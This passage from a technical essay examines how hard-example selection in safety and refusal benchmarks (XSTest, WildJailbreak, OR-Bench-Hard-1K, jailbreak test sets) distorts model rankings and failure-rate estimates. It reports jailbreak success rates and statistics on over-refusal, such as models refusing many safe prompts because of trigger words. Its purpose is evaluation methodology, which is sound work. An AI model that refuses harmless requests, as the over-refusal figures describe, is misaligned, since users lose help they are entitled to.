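Part of the trouble was in the labels, because the people who labelled the tweets saw them without context and may have mistaken ordinary features of African American English for hostility. Deleting other tweets doesn't correct those errors, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite the African American English tweets labelled toxic in the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and lowered the false alarms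 on African American English to 12.7% and the ratio between authors to 1.53. The researchers agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they sampled. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as labellers.

Removing features instead of examples can also have little effect. Fomin found that removing 14 suspicious features from a probe barely changed its performance on unseen datasets.

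### Pairing prompts that share wording

Adding examples takes more work but gives the curator more control. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually to change the right answer. For instance, they turned a review of a promising but unsuccessful film into a favourable one while keeping much of the wording. A contrast set is an original example and its edited versions, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets them all right.

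On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the reviews harder to understand. On Quoref, a reading test, a model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.4, and it was consistent on only 29.9% of the sets. People's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the edited questions were probably harder or less clear.

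The editors worked without consulting a model so that the sets would not reflect one model's weaknesses. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to refusals in *XSTest*. They wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about violence in video games, then edited them as little as possible to make unsafe prompts, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". In the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones.

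The unsafe prompts were essential because a low refusal rate on safe prompts can come from a model that refuses too little overall. A small model from the French company Mistral AI fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, had the opposite fault. It fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts and 38% of the safe ones, including 24 of the 25 that placed something violent in a safe context. Röttger and colleagues concluded that such models react to particular words without taking the rest of the sentence into account.

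The earlier example of how a trigger word can reverse its meaning also shows why pairs work. Suppose the curator writes a partner for each of the 2,000 prompts in that pool. Each partner has the opposite label but the same trigger word, or no trigger word if the original had none. Each cell gives the number of originals plus the number of partners.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger word | 800 + 100 = 900 | 100 + 800 = 900 |
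| Without one | 200 + 900 = 1,100 | 900 + 200 = 1,100 |

Half the prompts in each row are harmful, so the trigger word no longer predicts the label. The filter model in that example refused 95% of prompts with a trigger word and 10% of the others, regardless of their meaning. It responded correctly to 80% of the original pool, but would do so on exactly half of the paired set. It would handle both prompts correctly in only about 7% of the pairs, compared with 25% for a coin toss on each prompt.

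A curator can still select hard examples from a paired set, but only by keeping or dropping whole pairs. If the curator keeps both prompts whenever the model fails on either, the trigger word stays equally common under both labels. Keeping only the individual failures would leave 855 harmless prompts with a trigger word and 45 harmful ones, so the cue would reverse again.

Pairing neutralises only the words that both prompts share, so the edit can become a cue. If writers often make a violent request safe by adding "in a video game", the word "game" will predict "harmless". The curator should vary the edits, include some harmful requests that mention games, and repeat the word-count test on the finished set.

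A prompt's disguise can also give away its label, as with rewritten attacks that all use a fictional setting. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a training dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses, which varies disguise and harm separately:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Worded like a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, then had language models combine several tactics to disguise plain harmful and harmless requests. About 51% of the disguised prompts are harmful, so knowing that a prompt is disguised barely helps predict its label. But other cues may remain, because the harmful and harmless prompts are not closely matched pairs and language models wrote them all.

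### Balancing every word against the label

The strict standard mentioned earlier is that no single word should predict the label at all in a dataset meant to test understanding. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend it with the example of "amazing", a word more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones. A competent reader knows that a critic can also write "It's amazing how dull this is", so reads the rest of the sentence. On this view, a system that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to use it, which helps it sort ordinary reviews but doesn't amount to understanding them.

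Gardner and colleagues also model how such cues arise. Imagine that a word is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, but that a writer who thinks of a harmless prompt containing it discards the prompt with probability r and thinks of another. Among the finished prompts that contain the word, the share that are harmful is

1 / (2 − r)

Suppose equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts contain "kill". If the writer discards half of the harmless ones, 67% of the remaining prompts with that word are harmful. This share doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so collecting more from the same writer won't weaken the cue. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all avoid the same harmless uses of "kill". Gardner and colleagues suggest giving writers randomly chosen words to include. For a safety dataset, developers could give the same words to writers of harmful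 and harmless prompts.

Their analysis of edits looks at the edited examples without the originals, so it does not contradict the case for pairs. It shows that, under strong assumptions, edited examples are free of single-word cues if the edits change the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the typical figure was 43%, and most of the cues disappeared. In the edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the cues were as strong as before. In the paired pool above, the partners alone include 100 harmful and 800 harmless prompts with a trigger word, which is a strong cue in the opposite direction. Edits that always change the label therefore work only while the originals and their partners stay together.

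*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* illustrates the problem of word combinations with a tiny dataset. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing to learn, because the labels in this dataset depend entirely on the pairs. It is an open question whether a larger dataset can be balanced enough to prevent such errors and still leave something useful to learn.

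The paper also argues that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible, because people need default assumptions when they lack context. Most of us assume that someone who receives a present is pleased, and revise that if we learn more. A moderator who sees only the words "ransom note" has some reason to look more closely, even though the writer may be planning a children's treasure hunt. The paper makes an exception for social groups. A classifier should not treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, even if it predicts abuse in the data.

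Other critics divide words according to whether they affect the correct label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) treats a correlation between a word and a label as especially troubling when changing the word wouldn't change the correct label, because such a correlation often fails in other kinds of text. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that correlations in which the word affects the correct label but doesn't fully determine it are more common in language tasks.

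A curator who finds that "please" predicts the label should balance it across harmful and harmless prompts, because replacing it with "kindly" never makes a harmful request harmless. The word "bomb" can keep some of its predictive value because replacing it with "cake" often does make a harmful request harmless, but the dataset still needs enough harmless prompts about bombs to catch a model that relies on the word alone.

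### Training on the hard examples

A developer who has collected hundreds of failures will want to train on them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this approach with a randomised experiment. Crowd workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some worked without a model, while others earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that a model (BERT or the similar ELECTRA) answered wrongly. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

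Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped RoBERTa on three older adversarial test sets, where it scored between six and nine points higher than after training on ordinary questions. On 12 other datasets, the advantage mostly reversed. BERT did significantly better after ordinary training on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, it gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

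Keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT made the problem worse. When the researchers drew at random from all the questions the BERT group had written, including those BERT had answered correctly, its score on the biomedical questions rose to 30.3%. One likely reason is that writers drop the kinds of question a model handles well. In the development sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Mixing the hard questions with 23,100 older ones narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

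Kaushik and colleagues used the same model throughout, so their writers could keep using the same tricks to fool it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a longer experiment on language inference, in which writers worked for 20 rounds with no model to fool, a fixed model, or one that the researchers kept improving. The experiment tested models on new statements about the same passages, so it can't show whether more rounds would prevent the performance losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on unfamiliar datasets.

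The usual side effect of safety training on hard harmful prompts is over-refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured this by training Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The last column gives the success rate of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a separate collection of jailbreaks.

| Safety prompts added | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Refusals of disguised harmless requests | Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts | Success of DAN jailbreaks |
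|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Harmful only, disguised | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% | 44.3% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 14.0% |

When trained only on harmful prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Its refusals of XSTest's plain questions hardly changed, so it had apparently learned to refuse prompts because of their jailbreak-style wording. Adding harmless prompts to the training data removed nearly all of this over-refusal and also gave better protection against the DAN jailbreaks. Real users would probably see a higher refusal rate than 1.6%, because the same process generated the training prompts and the jailbreak-style test prompts.

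*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in newer models. Safety training led two of them to resist over 90% of harmful prompts, but also to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. According to the paper, this happens because a training step that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes in a similar way.

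The harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones to help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the phrases that set off refusals and built 248 harmless prompts around them. Adding these to the safety training reduced over-refusal much more than adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the general dataset Alpaca. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If 800 harmful training prompts contain a trigger word and no harmless ones do, every prompt with the word is still harmful after adding 22,000 harmless prompts without it, but only 76% are after adding 248 harmless prompts that contain it.

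### Which repair for which purpose

For a test set, pairs are the best of these repairs, once someone has corrected the labels. They keep the blatant requests that AFLite would tend to delete, and scoring by the number of pairs handled correctly exposes a model that refuses everything or nothing. Failures on such a test are more informative than passes. Röttger and colleagues point out that a failure on XSTest demonstrates a specific weakness, but a good score doesn't establish general strength, because no finite set covers every way of phrasing a request.

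For training, the evidence favours a broad mixture of ordinary examples, hard harmful prompts and harmless prompts with similar wording to the harmful ones. The mixture should also include writers' unsuccessful attempts to fool the model, because examples the model got wrong make a poor training set on their own. AFLite is worth trying when the pool is very large and the labels are reliable, since the developer can compare the filtered set with a random subset of the same size and abandon the filter if it doesn't help.

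A developer who needs pairs for both training and testing should have different people write each set. Otherwise the model can learn the writers' favourite edits in training and recognise them in the test. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing processes for the two sets for much the same reason.

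## Comparing models on examples that one of them helped select

Ranking models on a finished hard set tends to be unfair to the filter model if it is one of those ranked, because the set consists of prompts it got wrong. Running the filter model again on the set removes the effect of chance failures, but part of the disadvantage remains.

Suppose model A needlessly refuses many questions about weapons, and model B needlessly refuses just as many about medicines. A set made from A's mistakes will be full of questions like "Which museum has the best medieval swords?", and B will look better because it answers nearly all of them. Using B's mistakes instead would make A look better.

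### Why the filter model looks worse

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that A and B fail on a given prompt, and assume that one run has no influence on another. A curator runs A once on the whole pool and keeps its failures. The chance that A fails on a prompt in that run and B fails on it later is p_A × p_B. Averaging this over the pool and dividing by the share of prompts kept gives B's expected failure rate on the hard set:

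B's rate = E[p_A p_B] / E[p_A]

A's own rate on a fresh run follows the earlier formula for a single selection run:

A's rate = E[p_A²] / E[p_A]

Now suppose the two models are equally safe, in the sense that their failure probabilities have the same spread. If A has 100 prompts on which it fails 60% of the time, so does B, but they may be different prompts. This makes E[p_A²] equal to E[p_B²]. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, states that

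E[p_A p_B] ≤ √(E[p_A²] × E[p_B²])

and the right-hand side is now simply E[p_A²]. B's rate therefore cannot be higher than A's. The two are equal only if B fails exactly as often as A on every single prompt.

In the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts, the model failed 2.4% of the time overall and 19.1% of the time on a fresh run of the prompts it had failed. If B has the same spread of failure probabilities as that model, its expected score on the hard set is

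B's rate = 2.4% + 16.7% × r

where r is the correlation between p_A and p_B across the pool. B scores 2.4% if its failures are unrelated to A's, 10.8% if the correlation is 0.5, and 19.1% if the failures match. Two equally safe models can therefore appear to be eight times apart.

A less safe model can also rank above A on this hard set. For example, a model that fails 15% of the time on every prompt would have a 15% failure rate on the set, which is lower than A's, even though its overall failure rate is more than six times A's.

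Filtering with another model, C, instead of A doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of A and B. Their failure rates become E[p_C p_A]/E[p_C] and E[p_C p_B]/E[p_C], so the comparison is biased against whichever model shares more of C's failures. This is likely to be the model whose training is more similar to C's.

### Eighteen filter models on four tasks

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects with 18 language models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The researchers used each model in turn as the filter model, then tested all 18 on the remaining examples. They did this for the language-inference datasets SNLI and MultiNLI and for two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQa.

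The researchers adapted AFLite to filter the test examples separately, so its classifiers learned only from training data and a round could remove any number of test examples. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of them. They trained separate copies of the models for filtering and for testing, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. The penalty they measured therefore applies to a separately trained copy of the filter model, not to the copy whose features guided the selection.

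Stronger filter models generally produced harder sets. On the full MultiNLI test data, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the set filtered with the strongest model, DeBERTa v3 large, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The two common-sense tests also became harder, but most models still scored far above chance.

The models' ranking changed with the filter. On the common-sense tests, the better models tended to stay near the top, but strong filters greatly distorted the ranking on SNLI and MultiNLI. A model usually fell several places when a related model had done the filtering, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

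Phang and colleagues suggest that noise explains some of the instability. A strong filter leaves mostly examples on which every model is close to guessing, so a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. On the hardest MultiNLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%. If 18 models were evenly spaced across that range, neighbours would be 0.6 points apart, while the margin of error on 1,000 examples would be about ±3 points. Even before filtering, the six best models were within 1.2 points of each other on MultiNLI.

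Noise is a good explanation for why the order shuffles, but it doesn't explain well why filter models fall and never rise. A model in first place can only move down, but noise should make a model in the middle rise about as often as it falls. Selection better explains the consistent falls.

Filtering also kept the examples that people agreed on least. Five crowd workers had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test example, and a label needed at least three votes, so agreement on each example was at least 60%.

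| Examples | Agreement on MultiNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full test data | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Kept by the weakest filter model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Kept by BERT large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kept by the strongest filter model | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Removed by the strongest filter model in its first round | 90.6% | 89.6% |

On average, about 4.4 of the five workers agreed on an example's label in the full MultiNLI data, compared with 3.7 in the hardest version. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, how models rank on the hardest sets depends heavily on labels that a different group of workers might not have chosen.

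Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty in Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. They trained new copies of their models on SNLI and MultiNLI alone. Most scored at about chance on the second and third rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. The new copy of RoBERTa large scored markedly below chance, even though its training data differed from that of the versions the writers had faced. A question-answering dataset written against BERT, RoBERTa and an older model gave broadly similar results. But only two of the 18 models had been targets in either dataset, so this evidence is much more limited than the evidence from filtering.

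### How the filter models scored on OR-Bench-Hard-1K

OR-Bench-Hard-1K can be used to test for the same effect in chatbots. Cui and colleagues built it by randomly drawing about 1,000 harmless prompts from those that at least three large models had refused. They name six models used for this filtering: GPT-3.5 Turbo (the 2024 version), Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen 1.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also two of the three models that had voted on whether each prompt was safe.

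The table compares refusal rates on the 80,000-prompt pool and the hard set for these six models and a selection of others.

| Model | Filter model? | Refusals in the pool | Refusals in the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | no score | 88.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
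| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Mistral Medium | No | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | No | 2.4% | 38.4% |

The oldest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as many of the pool's prompts as Claude 3 Opus, but Claude 3 Opus looks much worse on the hard set. Someone using the hard-set scores to choose a model for a product that gets many sensitive but harmless questions could easily pick the wrong one.

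Qwen 1.5 72B and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused almost the same share of the pool, but their refusal rates on the hard set differ by a factor of nearly five. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 53.6% of the pool's prompts about sex, but no more than 6.8% in any other category. The five filter models with pool scores refused at most 10% of the prompts about sex, so few of those prompts could have received three refusals. The selection rule removed most of Gemini 1.0 Pro's mistakes because the filter models mostly didn't refuse the same prompts.

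The order of the three Llama 2 models reversed completely between the pool and the hard set. The 70B version refused the smallest share of the pool and the largest share of the hard set. In both sets, the gap between the 7B and 70B versions is far too large to be chance. Cui and colleagues noticed the reversal and suggest that how they built the hard set may be responsible. Differences in grading may also have contributed, because they detected refusals in the pool by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" but used GPT-4 to grade the hard set. In a check on one model, 34.7% of responses were refusals by the phrase search and 40.2% by GPT-4's grading.

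Twenty models have scores on both sets, and their two rankings are broadly similar (correlation 0.86). But all five filter models in this group rank worse on the hard set than in the pool, by one to four places. Of the other 15, six rank worse, seven rank better and two keep their place. This resembles the pattern Phang and colleagues found, although the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest refusal rate in the pool, so its rank could only get worse.

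The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't a filter model, but its scores on both sets are almost identical to those of Llama 3 70B. It apparently refused many of the same prompts as the filter models, which is enough to produce a high score on the hard set.

The six filter models also had unequal influence on selection. The three strictest, Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused 96%, 91% and 88% of the hard set. Even if no two of them complied with the same prompt, at least 75% of the prompts must have been refused by all three. If those refusals match the ones used for selection, these three models' refusals were enough to qualify at least three-quarters of the set, so selection depended mostly on them.

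Cui and colleagues warn that scores on the hard set are amplified and that the full pool is a better guide to normal use. OR-Bench is still used to rank models. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index that covers 56 models and includes a version of OR-Bench among its five tests. Models released since 2024 had no direct part in the selection, so the hard set does not penalise them for their own recorded mistakes. It could still penalise a new model that refuses the same kinds of prompt as the three strict models.

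### Jailbreaks written to beat earlier models

A similar problem arises when people or programs write new prompts against one model and then use them to test another. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to do worse on this test because attacker models had written the prompts to beat them.

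In each category, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. These prompts help detect whether Astra learned to recognise patterns in the training attackers' prompts, such as a recurring kind of fictional setting, without becoming safer in general.

Suppose Astra refused 97% of the prompts from the training attackers and 95% of those from the held-out attacker, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 70% of each. Astra's small drop would suggest that little of what it learned was specific to the training attackers. But its 25-point lead over Sol on the held-out prompts would still be hard to interpret, because the held-out attacker was also trying to beat earlier GPT models, so its prompts weren't equally well aimed at Astra and Sol.

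A fairer comparison would give attackers the same opportunity to adapt to each model. OpenAI's multi-turn test comes closer to this because its attackers adapt to a model's answers during the conversation. A model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. These attackers weren't used in Astra's training and differed considerably from those that were. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, so its lead probably isn't just a product of how OpenAI built the fixed set. However, an attacker whose developers had practised on older models might still be best at exploiting those models' weaknesses.

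### Choosing filter models more fairly

The simplest remedy is to select prompts using models that won't be ranked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) tests for gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It compares GPT-5.5 Instant with two other recent models on these prompts and finds no statistically meaningful difference. Because none of the three was used to select the prompts, the comparison is fairer than one that included GPT-4o-mini, but it could still favour whichever model least resembles GPT-4o-mini.

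Using several filter models reduces this dependence on one model's weaknesses. Suppose a curator takes equal numbers of failures from several models that each have the same spread of failure probabilities as the model in the earlier pool. If the models' failures are unrelated, their expected scores on a fresh run are as follows:

| Number of filter models | Score of each filter model | Score of an equally safe outsider |
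|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 2.4% |

All the filter models now have the same disadvantage, so the set is fair for comparing them with each other. A model that wasn't used as a filter still has a noticeable advantage over them, even when there are ten filter models. The filter models' failures also need to be largely unrelated, so three sizes of Llama 2 would add much less than three models from different developers.

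Taking equal numbers of examples from each model stops the one with the most failures from dominating the set. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on attacks from public contests in which people try to break many anonymous models, which makes it harder to target one developer's product. But in the contest that ended on November 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% against the easiest. If both models got the same number of attempts and a curator kept every successful attack, the easiest model would supply 38 attacks for each one from the hardest.

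Requiring several models to fail on the same prompt removes failures peculiar to one model, as happened with Gemini 1.0 Pro, but it can also increase the proportion of wrong labels. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining different filter models, but note that this takes more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed labels, which appeared with every filter they tried.

### Leaving out a model's own selections

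If a filter model has to appear in the ranking, the evaluator can leave out the prompts it helped select. Suppose five filter models each selected an equal batch of prompts. To compare one of them, A, with a model that selected none, the evaluator drops A's batch. To compare A with another filter model, B, the evaluator drops both of their batches and tests the two models on the remaining three. If the evaluator dropped only each model's own batch, A and B would be scored on different sets of prompts.

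When the curator required several models to fail, the evaluator has to apply the rule again without the models under comparison. For example, a comparison of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B could use only the prompts that at least three of the other four filter models refused. This would leave far fewer prompts, so a rule of two out of four might be more practical. Either rule requires the curator to save each filter model's verdict on every prompt in the pool. Leaving out the verdicts of close relatives of the compared models is also sensible, because Phang and colleagues found that the penalty passes from one copy of a model to another.

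There is another fair comparison if the curator has separate sets of A's and B's failures from the same pool. The evaluator tests each model on the other's failures and divides the results:

(A's rate on B's failures) / (B's rate on A's failures) = E[p_A] / E[p_B]

The shared term E[p_A p_B] cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how similar the models' failures are. If A fails on 12% of B's mistakes and B fails on 6% of A's, A fails twice as often as B in the pool. The method is most useful when only the failures were kept, because the original pool results would give this ratio directly. The method requires each set to contain all of a model's failures or a random sample of them, and the estimate is very noisy if the two models rarely fail on the same prompts.

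### Testing the difference and checking the pool

When two models answer the same prompts, a paired significance test is the right way to check whether the gap in their pass rates could be due to chance. OpenAI used the exact McNemar test, which is a paired test, to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on its Production Benchmarks. The test excludes prompts that both models passed or both failed, then computes the probability that fair coin tosses would divide the remaining prompts at least as unevenly.

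The newer model's score fell from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content and from 0.904 to 0.827 on hate. Only the drop on sexual content, the smaller of the two, was statistically significant. A larger drop can fail to reach significance when its category has fewer prompts, or when the models disagree often but in both directions.

A significance test can't correct for selection, however. Suppose that B is as safe as A and that its failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. On a fresh run of the 240 hard prompts that A failed, A might fail 46 and B 26, with 12 failures in common, which leaves 34 prompts that only A failed and 14 that only B failed. The McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.006, which most people would consider strong evidence that A is less safe. A does perform worse on these prompts, but the curator chose them because A had failed on them.

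For this reason, an evaluator should also report how the models rank on the unfiltered pool, or on a large random sample of it. Even a pool too saturated to separate similar models can reveal large reversals, like the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. When the rankings disagree, the evaluator can identify the categories that cause the reversal and check whether the filter models were especially weak in them.

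If the original pool is unavailable, prompts chosen in another way provide a partial check. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant for factual errors on conversations in which users had reported mistakes by earlier models, a choice that favours the newer model. It also tested the model on ordinary ChatGPT conversations that relied heavily on facts and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant was significantly more accurate than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, so selecting conversations for earlier models' mistakes can't fully explain its lead.

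## Estimating ordinary-use failure rates from a hard set

Even a fair ranking leaves a buyer unsure how often each model fails in ordinary use. In OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the difficult prompts about hate. Williams and colleagues found hateful output in 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5 replies to ChatGPT users. The benchmark rate is about a thousand times higher.

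### How selection changes the mix

A failure rate in use is an average over everything that users ask:

rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each w is the share of conversations of one kind, and each f is the model's failure rate on that kind. Choosing hard examples changes the w's. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of questions about illegal drugs and 0.01% of everything else. If drug questions are 0.1% of conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.02% + 0.01% = 0.03%. If drug questions are half of a hard set, the overall rate on that set is about 10%.

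Selecting hard examples changes the mix of languages, conversation lengths and user intentions as well as topics. If the filter model is weak in Swahili, the set will have too many Swahili prompts, and if it loses track of long conversations, the set will have too many of those. A set of successful jailbreaks comes entirely from people who were trying to get past a refusal, which few customers ever do.

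An evaluator can weight the scores so that each topic and language counts in proportion to its share of ordinary use. This helps, but the estimated failure rate will usually still be too high, because the drug questions in the set, for example, are harder than typical drug questions.

### Abuse detectors and football

Researchers who study abusive language met this problem well before chatbots were common. Abuse is rare (0.1% to 3% of tweets, by one estimate), so dataset builders looked for it where it was likely to appear. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined how this affected six datasets.

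The most widely used abusive-language dataset had 16,165 tweets, which its creators found by searching for words that often accompany abuse. About 35% of the tweets were abusive. Many discussed whether women should be football commentators, so "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. In a dataset closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were all insults, swear words and slurs.

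Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the 16,165 tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

The usual test had not revealed this. On held-out parts of its own dataset, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases in one number). Removing 25 topic words lowered the score to 74.7, and the same kind of classifier scored only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets. Authorship was also a problem, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising three people.

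The six datasets came from different websites, so it is hard to separate the effect of the sampling from the effect of the site. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore drew both kinds of sample from the same collections. On Wikipedia discussions, a classifier's F1 score for abusive comments was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with samples chosen by topic, such as immigration or feminism. On a larger collection of comments from another site, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Sampling by topic lowered the score on both sites, but the difference between the sites was larger. Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so their scores don't measure false alarms on ordinary posts, where the football classifier did so badly.

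Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this selection in *HateDay* by having people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. The tweets covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and on average 0.7% were hateful. They measured detectors by average precision, which summarises what share of a detector's flags are correct as its threshold changes. It averaged 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on short test cases written to probe known difficulties.

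Part of that drop occurs because a detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 0.7% in the random tweets and much higher in a dataset enriched with hate. But the low figure still reflects what a moderator would experience. The detectors also confused hate with ordinary rudeness, which is far more common, and the academic datasets emphasised different targets. In the German sample, for instance, 66% of the hate targeted political groups.

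The size of the drop was unpredictable. Perspective, a widely used detector, fell from 40.1% on the French academic data to 37.7% on random French tweets, but from 58.9% to 10.1% in English. Applying one correction to all the academic scores would not have given the scores on random tweets.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

If an evaluator knows how likely each conversation was to enter the set, there is a standard way to undo the selection. Each checked conversation counts for more if it was less likely to be there. With N conversations in total,

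estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if conversation i failed and 0 if it didn't, πᵢ is its chance of selection, and the sum covers the conversations that the evaluator checked. A failure with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 failures. It will be missing from 99 samples out of 100, so on average it contributes exactly one, which is why the method is unbiased.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations and an automatic monitor flags 1,000 of them. An evaluator checks every flagged conversation and a random sample of 2,000 from the rest.

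| Group | Conversations | Checked | Failures found | Weight of each failure | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 999,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 201 | | 699.5 |

Pooling the checked conversations gives 201 failures in 3,000, or 6.7%. The weighted estimate is 699.5 in a million, or 0.07%, which is almost a hundred times lower.

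The estimate is also very uncertain, because 71% of it comes from one failure. Finding one failure in 2,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 0.001% to 0.28%, or between 13 and 2,780 failures among all the conversations the monitor didn't flag. Adding the 200 known failures gives a 95% range of roughly 0.02% to 0.30% for the whole service. If the evaluator checked 20,000 unflagged conversations and found ten failures, the estimate would be the same but the range would shrink to about 0.04% to 0.11%.

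Large weights also magnify grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would produce about two false failures among the 2,000, and the weighting would count them as about 1,000. A person should therefore read every failure with a large weight.

Checking all 1,000 flagged conversations does little to improve the estimate of the overall failure rate. If the rates in the table are right, a simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would measure the overall rate slightly more precisely, although it would contain only about two failures. The most precise allocation of 3,000 checks would put only about 50 in the flagged group. The reason to check all 1,000 is to give developers 200 failures to read.

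### When the chances are zero or unknown

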